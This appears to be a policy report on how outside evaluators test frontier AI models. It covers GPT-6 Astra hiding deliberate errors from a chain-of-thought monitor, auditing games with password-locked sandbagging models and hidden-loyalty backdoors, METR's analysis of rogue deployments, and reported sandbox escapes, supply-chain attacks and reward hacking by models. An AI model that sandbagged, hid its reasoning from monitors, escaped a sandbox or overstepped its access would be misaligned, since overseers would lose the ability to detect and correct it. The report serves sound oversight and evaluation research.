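In its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, published in OpenAI's system card, AISI focused on whether people could still monitor the model by reading its reasoning. One test used mathematics problems that the model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could read. Astra's time horizon on these problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

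AISI also told the models to follow rules about how they wrote their chains of thought. Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. High compliance is worrying because a model that can control what its reasoning looks like might be able to hide its intentions. AISI could still generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed than that of earlier models.

These results show that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI did not test whether Astra does evade monitors, and makes no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall. AISI had limited time and did not complete any tests with Astra acting as an agent.

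In its own evasion tests, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide this from a monitor reading its chain of thought. The monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming. Because Astra was following instructions, the tests don't show whether it would choose to do this, but they do show how much AISI could not settle in its short test.

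On 28 September, after the release, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had reason to simulate this because agents in one of its live cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations that summer. OpenAI had simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings can both be true, since a model may improve on everyday work and get worse in one unusual situation. An evaluator who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had no reason to suspect the increase in supply-chain attacks.

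AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from the institute's pre-deployment tests that several properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Which findings needed special access?

An ordinary user with enough skill and patience could have made more of these findings than the companies' accounts suggest.

| Finding | Could a skilled ordinary user have made it? |
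|---|---|
| CAISI's two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent | Probably, after release |
| AISI's reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Some of them, more slowly and at the risk of a ban |
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers | Perhaps those in released versions, but not those in prototypes |
| No sabotage found in Claude models | Largely, once the models were public |
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, once the model was public |
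| Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning | Probably not |
| Astra's control over its raw chain of thought | No |
| Missing summaries of Astra's reasoning | Yes |

CAISI attacked a product that customers could already use. Early access helped its staff understand the system sooner, but the scarce resource was a team that knew both conventional hacking and AI agents. The case for privileged access is stronger for AISI's work on the biological safeguards, where OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the extra tools and information. An institute that has the safeguard designs and doesn't fear a ban should find more flaws than a criminal would. That is a good reason to give it the designs, but it also makes the number of reports a poor guide to how easily a criminal could get through.

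In the sabotage study, early access mainly let AISI test sooner. AISI built its simulation from traffic that any customer could observe, and it found that the released Opus 4.5 scored very similarly to the snapshot on several measures of evaluation awareness. Seeing the full chain of thought made the researchers more confident that they had not missed a hidden motive. But even when neither model was reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested about twice as often as the Opus snapshot, so the researchers could have ranked the two on this measure from the models' replies alone.

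The Astra results vary more in the access they required. OpenAI has no plans to let the public switch off the model's reasoning, so the mathematics test seems to have needed a special setting. Testers also have to see the raw chain of thought to measure the model's control over it. But AISI also noticed that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Those summaries came through the interface that customers use, so any customer who relied on them to supervise an agent could have noticed the same thing.

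### What stayed out of view

None of this access let the testers watch the developers train their models. METR thought it a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's staff noticed and reported it to METR, because this suggested that they would notice something worse. METR also warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to hide them. The warning is more persuasive than the reassurance, since staff who notice open misbehaviour may still miss misbehaviour that a model hides.

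Astra drew fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol and was better at hiding misbehaviour when told to, the combination METR was worried about. The fewer flags could mean that Astra was hiding misbehaviour or that better training had reduced it. To tell which, an evaluator would need to know what OpenAI changed in training and whether any change rewarded the model for looking good to a monitor. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, but a tester with only the finished model cannot check this. METR thinks an ordinary pre-deployment test cannot settle such questions, because they require deep access to the company's internal systems.

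Outsiders also saw little of how the companies used their own models. METR learned about the incidents that OpenAI chose to share and could not independently count those that staff had missed or left out. OpenAI was already using Astra internally before the launch. Government testers have had at least some view of internal defences, and in July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that leading companies use on their own systems. Attacking a monitor shows what it can catch, but testers would still need the company's records to know what it has caught and whether anyone responded.

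Company decisions were even harder to see. In the Astra system card, OpenAI promises not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it gives no figure for the limit. AISI can measure how much monitorability falls from one model to the next, but it cannot tell from those measurements how close OpenAI is to the point where it would hold a model back.

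## Access to the weights

When AISI tested Claude and GPT-6 Astra, it could do only what Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems allowed. An evaluator with a model's weights can run the model on computers the developer doesn't control, so the developer cannot see the questions, limit the number of attempts or change the model during a test.

The evaluator can also alter the model. If the model does badly on hacking tasks, training it on a few correct solutions may show that it already had the ability. Further training can remove a model's refusals, and so can abliteration, a technique that suppresses the internal signal for refusing.

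With the weights, an evaluator can also read the model's activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe. To build one that detects dishonesty, researchers tell the model to play an honest character and then a dishonest one, record its activations each time, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. They then use the formula to score new answers for signs of dishonesty. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into a large number of features, many of which match a recognisable idea, such as admitting a possible mistake. Researchers can also steer the model by changing its activations as it runs, for example to push it towards honesty.

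Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe many such techniques and complain that black-box testing mostly amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". This is a reasonable complaint about tests of a model's aims, but it is unfair to tests in which the model has to break into a computer. Researchers have tested whether the deeper techniques do better by planting secrets in models and having other people look for them.

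### Searching for a planted secret

Marks and colleagues set up a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Some researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, and others, with different kinds of access, tried to identify it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

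Direct questions are about the weakest method an outsider can try, so this comparison overstates the advantage of the internal tools. *Pando* (2026), a later benchmark, argues for comparing these tools with the best that prompting can achieve for the same effort, because an apparent gain from reading a model's internals may come from better questioning. The game also had no innocent models designed to attract false accusations.

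*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that AISI's researchers ran with colleagues from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research non-profit. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning that they did worse than they could on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. A blue team of the same size received the weights and test results of all five and had to identify the sandbagging models.

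The red team made deliberate underperformance hard to detect. It built Cedar by training a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to copy the answers of a much smaller Llama, down to the probability of each word, so Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weak model. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and its password was the indentation of the list of available tools. It showed its full ability when the indent was two spaces and underperformed when it was the usual four. Among the honest models, Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was a copy of the small Llama with idle layers added to make it look bigger.

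The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations, but could not train the models. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train them.

| Model | What it was | Suspicion before training | Suspicion after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
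| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team probably exaggerated these percentages, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model. But in the first round it got only one model right and was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It was also 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was essentially the same small Llama that the team was using as its trusted baseline.

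The blue team relied mostly on the models' outputs, which misled it. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. An AI agent that read the transcripts flagged Baobab partly because its accuracy on one test was 49.9%, which might have been an attempt to look neither weak nor strong.

The probes did better. They gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tests, and no other model scored high as consistently. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and didn't work on Oak. The blue team had the right evidence about Cedar but didn't trust it enough to use it. The team needed a better way to check its probes rather than more access.

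Training was the best way to detect hidden ability. For each test, the blue team took one correct solution by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, and repeatedly trained the model under test on it. Cedar's scores jumped, which showed that it had been hiding ability. The team ran out of time to try this on hacking tasks and so did not flag Oak. Later analysis found that the same method would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so training can also exaggerate how much a model was hiding. Training even raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by ten points, although Baobab was hiding nothing.

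Training on a different task exposed Cedar but not Oak, which held back selectively. Training the models not to refuse cut their refusals almost to zero but exposed neither, and their scores mostly got worse. The helpful-only models that AISI asks developers for may therefore still be sandbagging, even if they never refuse.

The blue team classified two of the five models correctly. If it had called all five honest, it would have got three right.

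Taylor and colleagues conclude from the training results that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model is can train it on a correct demonstration and record the higher score, without deciding whether the model was holding back or needed the help. This requires a correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended research. A model might also perform well whenever it recognises training and hold back elsewhere. Training may also recover abilities more easily from password-locked models than from models that have their own reasons for hiding them.

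The blue team held the weights throughout, but its best method, training the model on one demonstration, did not require a copy of them. A developer could let outsiders do this training through an interface. It could also give them the activations that probes need without handing over the weights.

### Are the internal tools worth it?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses.

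With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI model to write many varied openings. The model under investigation then continued these as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to withhold information. Tools that read or changed activations did less well. On the models easiest to audit, five of these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but steering for honesty cut success across all the models to 22.3%.

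These results suggest that seeing more of a model doesn't always mean finding more. But they don't fully support relying on ordinary API access, because two of the successful tools go beyond what a chat window offers and a developer would have to allow them. These tools are having the model continue plain text and prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. The agent's own limits also affected the results. It sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to guess correctly, so a more capable auditor might learn more from the same internals.

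Access to a model's internals seems to help most when the model doesn't explain its decisions faithfully. *Pando* compared models that explained their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When explanations were faithful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When they were misleading or absent, methods that use gradients to trace which parts of the input drove a decision did better than prompting, while most other internal methods still failed.

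*How to train your model organism* (2026) provides similar evidence from audits of clinical models with planted biases. Auditors who used only prompts did better the more often a model's output mentioned its bias (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools also helped with some biases. All three tools helped on models with a racial bias, but steering made auditors less successful when the bias was about age.

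Access to internals is therefore a safeguard against models that stay silent or lie about their reasons. It is more valuable because GPT-6 Astra can solve problems without written reasoning and can control what its reasoning looks like when told to. But it is still a poor safeguard. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, a November 2026 paper, notes that probes work differently from model to model and generalise badly from one kind of deception to another.

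Some hidden behaviors may be easier to find by looking outside the model. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one particular politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations and behaved normally in nearly all others. Five black-box techniques detected nothing, even when the auditors knew what kind of conversation would trigger the behavior. When the auditors knew the politician instead, the best technique succeeded in five of 30 attempts.

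An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could identify the harmful examples, although it became less precise as the share of harmless data grew. An evaluator who had downloaded one of these models could not have used this method, because weights do not come with the training data. Lamerton and Roger did not try probes or other internal methods, which might have worked.

### What a planted flaw can show

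These games are better evidence that an audit can fail than that it works. Several skilled people with access to Cedar's weights failed to catch it after one person-month of work in total. If a similar team with similar tools finds nothing wrong with a real model, that should therefore be only weakly reassuring.

A tool's success at finding a planted flaw may depend on how the researchers planted it. In AuditBench, some models learned a behaviour from documents that described it and others from example conversations. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of the models that had learned from documents. Its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on the models that had learned from conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a flaw from ordinary training would resemble. *Would this change your answer?* (2026),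 which tests explanations of models' behaviour, also leaves open whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

A real sandbagger could be easier to catch than Cedar, which was trained directly to underperform. A model without that training might have to reason about when to hold back and how to do so convincingly, and its chain of thought might reveal this. But a real sandbagger could also be harder to catch, because it might adapt when testers try to draw out its abilities, which Cedar could not do. The sandbagging experiment covered ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, and had only one blue team, so its scores can't be used to estimate the odds of catching a real sandbagger.

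### What governments have learned from open weights

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so governments can examine them without asking. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. That November, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

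CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 shows the value of independent testing. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were about two months old, but CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and two of them used non-public questions, which DeepSeek was much less likely to have trained on. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly.

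CAISI could have found the difference without the weights by asking the same questions through DeepSeek's interface, but that would have sent its private questions to DeepSeek.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that a government may make little use of a model's weights even when it has them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, but tested it by giving it tasks, much as it would have through an interface. It did not test a version with the model's trained refusals removed, though it noted that anyone who hosts the model can remove them. Its results on safeguards therefore show only what an attacker can get by prompting. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference to the hacking scores, because GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved writing attack code. NIST's news list shows that the series of assessments continued at least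 to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026.

Having the weights makes it easier to run a full set of tests. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot had released the model but before it published the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of cyber tests, according to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark and was less certain than those for other models. They still found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

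The same month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models take 4 to 7 months to match the hacking skills of closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs on the simulated company network, then looked for the earliest closed models with similar results.

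On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI found the same match with its own cyber tests, which makes the result more credible. On the company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the headline less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when new.

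AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also didn't try to maximise the open models' performance, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. Safeguards hardly slowed its testers, who asked again when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task. A long run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker who accepts an older level of skill can afford many more attempts.

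### Closed weights and the fear of theft

It is harder to establish whether any government has held the weights of a closed model. For its GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud interfaces, with the companies' outer filters switched off for the capability tests. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed the deepest access they knew of at AISI and CAISI, and the list does not include weights. Neither source rules out that an agency has had them under confidential terms.

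The main objection to sharing weights is that someone might steal them. AISI's work on open models shows that once weights are out, anyone can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors, and the developer can't take the weights back. A thief would also have the model's capabilities 4 to 7 months before an open model caught up. Each outside evaluator with a copy is another target, and a small non-profit is unlikely to protect it as well as the company that built the model. Tlaie and Farrell add that intruders might tamper with the model or the evaluation, and that insiders are a risk as well as foreign governments.

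Researchers have proposed several layers of protection for the weights. Confidentiality agreements and contracts give evaluators a reason to be careful, but they will not stop a foreign intelligence service. A company can also keep the weights on its own premises and have evaluators work there. Tlaie and Farrell preferred this option in March 2025 but thought it unfeasible at the time. The on-site work at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 suggests that they were too pessimistic about whether companies would admit evaluators, though working on site does not by itself give evaluators access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest "clean rooms", isolated physical or digital spaces where people can analyse sensitive material with less risk of a leak.

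A controlled interface is often simpler. Many techniques for studying a model's internals need only part of them, such as the activations of one layer, which the company can supply on request. For techniques that need the whole model, the company can offer the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues would limit the risk by reserving full white-box access for special cases, such as a model far more capable than earlier ones or a test that will decide whether a company releases a model.

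The developer still sees the tests if it runs the interface, and evaluators have good reasons to keep their questions private. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes a way to protect both the model and the test. The developer and the evaluator agree to use a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from whoever hosts it. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test. Each can inspect the other's code with the confidential parts blacked out, and software confirms that the hidden parts contain only permitted operations. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.

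The US government has taken some interest in this approach. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure computation. Its software includes PySyft, which *Double Blind Evals* uses. According to ExecutiveGov, PySyft lets researchers analyse information without seeing it.

An enclave suits a test that the evaluator can write down in advance. The method that finally exposed Cedar, training a model on one correct demonstration and measuring its score again, should work well there. Exploratory work is harder because the company must approve each new computation, while an investigator who finds something odd wants to try another idea at once. The evaluator also needs proof that the model in the enclave is the one the company's customers or staff use.

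## Employee-like access: the argument for it and the first assessments

A model's weights don't show what permissions its developer gives it, who reads the alarms it sets off, or what went wrong during its training. An evaluator has to learn these things from the company, and an embedded assessor is supposed to learn them much as an employee would.

### What an embedded assessor gets

"Employee-like" is a vague standard because employees of the same company have different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues make it more precise in a September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, which comes mostly from the research group GovAI. They think an assessor should see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. They also think that if the assessor asks for more, the company should either provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

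The assessor gets information from infrastructure, people and documents. The assessor can directly test the infrastructure, which is the systems the company uses to run, watch and contain its models, such as monitoring software, training environments and sandboxes (closed environments that keep an agent away from other systems). Access to people includes interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and internal messaging channels. The documents include the results of the company's own assessments, logs of what its agents did, and incident reports.

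Most assessments need all of these, because each helps to check the others. Suppose a document states that someone reviews every serious alarm within an hour. The document alone gives the assessor no reason to test this on a Saturday, but an engineer who handles the alarms may mention that reviews can take longer at weekends. The assessor can then set off a harmless alarm on a Saturday and time the response.

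Tests on live systems can cause false alerts or disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies label the assessor's traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts it causes. However, the tests would then not show how staff respond to an alert they believe is real.

Companies also worry about their secrets. An assessor in the office may overhear conversations or see screens unrelated to the assessment, and employees may say more when chatting than in a formal interview. The usual precautions are company laptops, limited permissions, activity logs and a waiting period before the assessor can join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strict enough rules, an assessor could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

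They recommend first assessing how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models are aligned. As far as they know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of the controls on what agents can do. Companies may be especially reluctant to reveal these controls, because a description of a sandbox could help someone break out of it.

### The argument for moving in

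GovAI's researchers and Apollo Research make much the same case for embedding, and it rests on four claims:

1. Some of the most serious risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally.
2. The size of these risks depends on what the company does as well as on the model.
3. Outsiders cannot see what the company does.
4. People who work inside the company but are independent of it can.

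Recent incidents show that models can cause serious trouble before release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during internal cyber tests. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

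Some behavior can also be easier to detect during training than in the finished model. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements of OpenAI's o3, which mentioned the possibility of being tested in 2% of cases at the start of one stage of training and in more than 20% later. A tendency to scheme could grow in the same way, then become hidden before release if the model learned to word its reasoning innocently.

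But this is an argument for earlier testing, which a company can allow without giving outsiders employee-like access. It can offer them a checkpoint through the same kind of interface as a finished model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this costs little and need not delay a release. A first pilot could be simpler still, with the evaluator writing tests and the company running them on its own checkpoints. Remote tests can show that a tendency is growing, but to find out why, the evaluator needs to see the training data and the rewards, which companies guard much more closely.

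The claim about company practice is also probably correct. A model that can read its own weights and start training runs is more dangerous than the same model writing code in a sandbox, and the company decides which of these it may do. Apollo's examples of company practice include whether monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond when a model behaves badly.

But companies' practices change quickly. A company can repair a monitor the week after an assessment and break it again a month later, so a finding may be out of date before anyone publishes it. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They also note that few organisations are qualified to do this. Continuous assessment of several companies would probably occupy most of the qualified people now available, including those who do pre-release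 tests.

Another reason for deeper access, given by Apollo Research (2026), is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Records of the model's ordinary work inside the company would help, since nobody staged that work as a test. Tools that read the model's activations might also help. A company could provide either remotely, so this argument supports more access but doesn't settle where the evaluator should work.

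### How much METR learned from outside

The best test of whether outsiders can see company practice is the project behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which relied mostly on asking the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly AI was improving.

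METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that was hard to stop. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

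| Question | What METR concluded | Non-public evidence it used |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, where progress is cheap to check; much weaker at strategy and stealth | Internal models; accounts of how staff used agents |
| Would they do harm? | On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits; METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios | Incidents that companies reported privately; information about training |
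| Would safeguards stop them? | Monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail | Facts about model architecture; descriptions of monitoring; one exercise inside Anthropic |

The information about architecture was especially valuable. METR learned that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down, so a model with a complicated plan would have to write the plan where a monitor could read it. An outsider could not have learned this by sending prompts, but a company can explain it in an email. METR also tested models without written reasoning on four benchmarks, though the results apply only to the questions tested, while the architecture limits what a model can do on any question.

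This finding applied to the models of early 2026. GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without written reasoning, which is still far from planning a rogue deployment that way, but METR would need to check again for each new generation of models.

METR also relied on statements that it had no good way to check. The companies told it that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which matters because such training may teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the reader. A company could answer honestly without knowing that it had influenced the reasoning by accident. Anthropic has reported that an error in its reward setup let the contents of a model's scratchpad, where it writes its reasoning, affect the reward in 8% of training episodes. An assessor who could examine the training system might have found such an error, whereas a questionnaire would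 reveal it only if someone at the company already knew about it.

METR also drew on its March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, so the project was not entirely remote. In that pilot, one assessor found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. Anthropic could not have reported these weaknesses in answer to questions, because it did not know about them.

So outsiders can see some company practice. METR learned enough by asking to reach a conclusion about four companies at once, and it credits this access with letting it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. But outsiders mostly can't check what a company tells them or find what it has missed. They also depend on companies agreeing to take part. METR let any participant leave without disclosure before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined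 and then withdrew.

### Can an insider be independent?

The remaining claim is that independent people inside the company can see what outsiders miss. That is difficult, because they have to understand systems that others built, often within weeks. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise holds that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it.

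Apollo argues that spotting a scheming model takes different skills from building a capable one. Companies don't compete on those skills, so an outside group can develop them and spread the cost across several developers. This division of labour is sensible, but an evaluator with only one cooperative client can't spread the cost, so the arrangement works only if such assessments become routine, as Apollo says.

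Some evidence suggests that companies need a second opinion. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus", which pursued rewards even when doing so defeated the purpose of its instructions. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's staff reported the tests' failure themselves, so the case also shows that insiders can catch their own mistakes, though not how many they miss.

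Working inside the company also doesn't guarantee that assessors see everything. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessors to be better at noticing omissions because they can compare what the company tells them with what they observe. That seems likely only if the assessors can move around freely.

Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. An assessor that expects years of further work from a company has an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel with it. Payment need not make an assessment worthless, though, since financial auditors have long taken fees from the companies they audit.

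Even an evaluator with no fee at stake may hold back. METR has acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with companies and that this influenced its choices in the Frontier Risk Report, most of which it prepared from outside. Months of daily contact with the people whose work an assessor is judging could make this worse, but could also give the assessor a better sense of whom to believe. No published study has compared the two effects in AI companies.

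### The pledges of September 2026

After the short engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI, company heads began to promise evaluators more access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but committed their companies to very little.

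Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the fullest description of what a company has promised. Evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and speak directly to staff. They could report incidents, look for blind spots and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's work at Anthropic, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

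The lack of standards makes the promises hard to enforce. On 22 September OpenAI announced that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026), it named no partner and set no terms of access. A week later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that the whole effort "may not amount to much" if evaluators got too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

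In October Anthropic started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, and has held early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

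### OpenAI's first phase

The four assessors that OpenAI named on 16 November 2026 have quite different subjects and purposes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
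| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and past transcripts |

Apollo has the broadest assignment. Its team of six will spend its four months looking for what Apollo calls subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to continue safely:

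- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming reveal no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

The pilot at OpenAI is supposed to test all four claims. For the claim about training, Apollo's team can study the data, the checkpoints and the records of what OpenAI changed during training. An outsider with only the finished model could hardly do this, and it is where embedding helps most.

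The claim about internal use is much harder to establish because it covers every time OpenAI's staff used the model. Finding no attempts in 30,000 randomly chosen sessions would not rule out a rate of about 100 attempts per million sessions, even if Apollo recognised every attempt it saw.

A clean record in tests and internal use is therefore much weaker evidence if a model can plan subversion without leaving readable traces. OpenAI's own tests give reason to doubt that such planning would be detected, because Astra hid most of its deliberate errors from a monitor when told to. Apollo might show that models don't do this unprompted, but it will have trouble showing that someone would notice if they did.

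METR's first assignment is narrower and may go deeper. METR is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that pass a check, which can reward cheating if the check is poor. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the agreed limits. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's announcement of a preliminary agreement for METR to assess the company's monitors as well.

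Transluce starts its six-week assessment in early December. Its staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and run some of their own tests on the models available. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides the computing power and workspace. The two organizations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but an assessment whose main readers work for the company gives the public less of a check than the other three assessments do.

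None of the four had published findings from this programme by early December 2026. Transluce was only starting, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and the detectability of subversion.

### Is this employee-level access?

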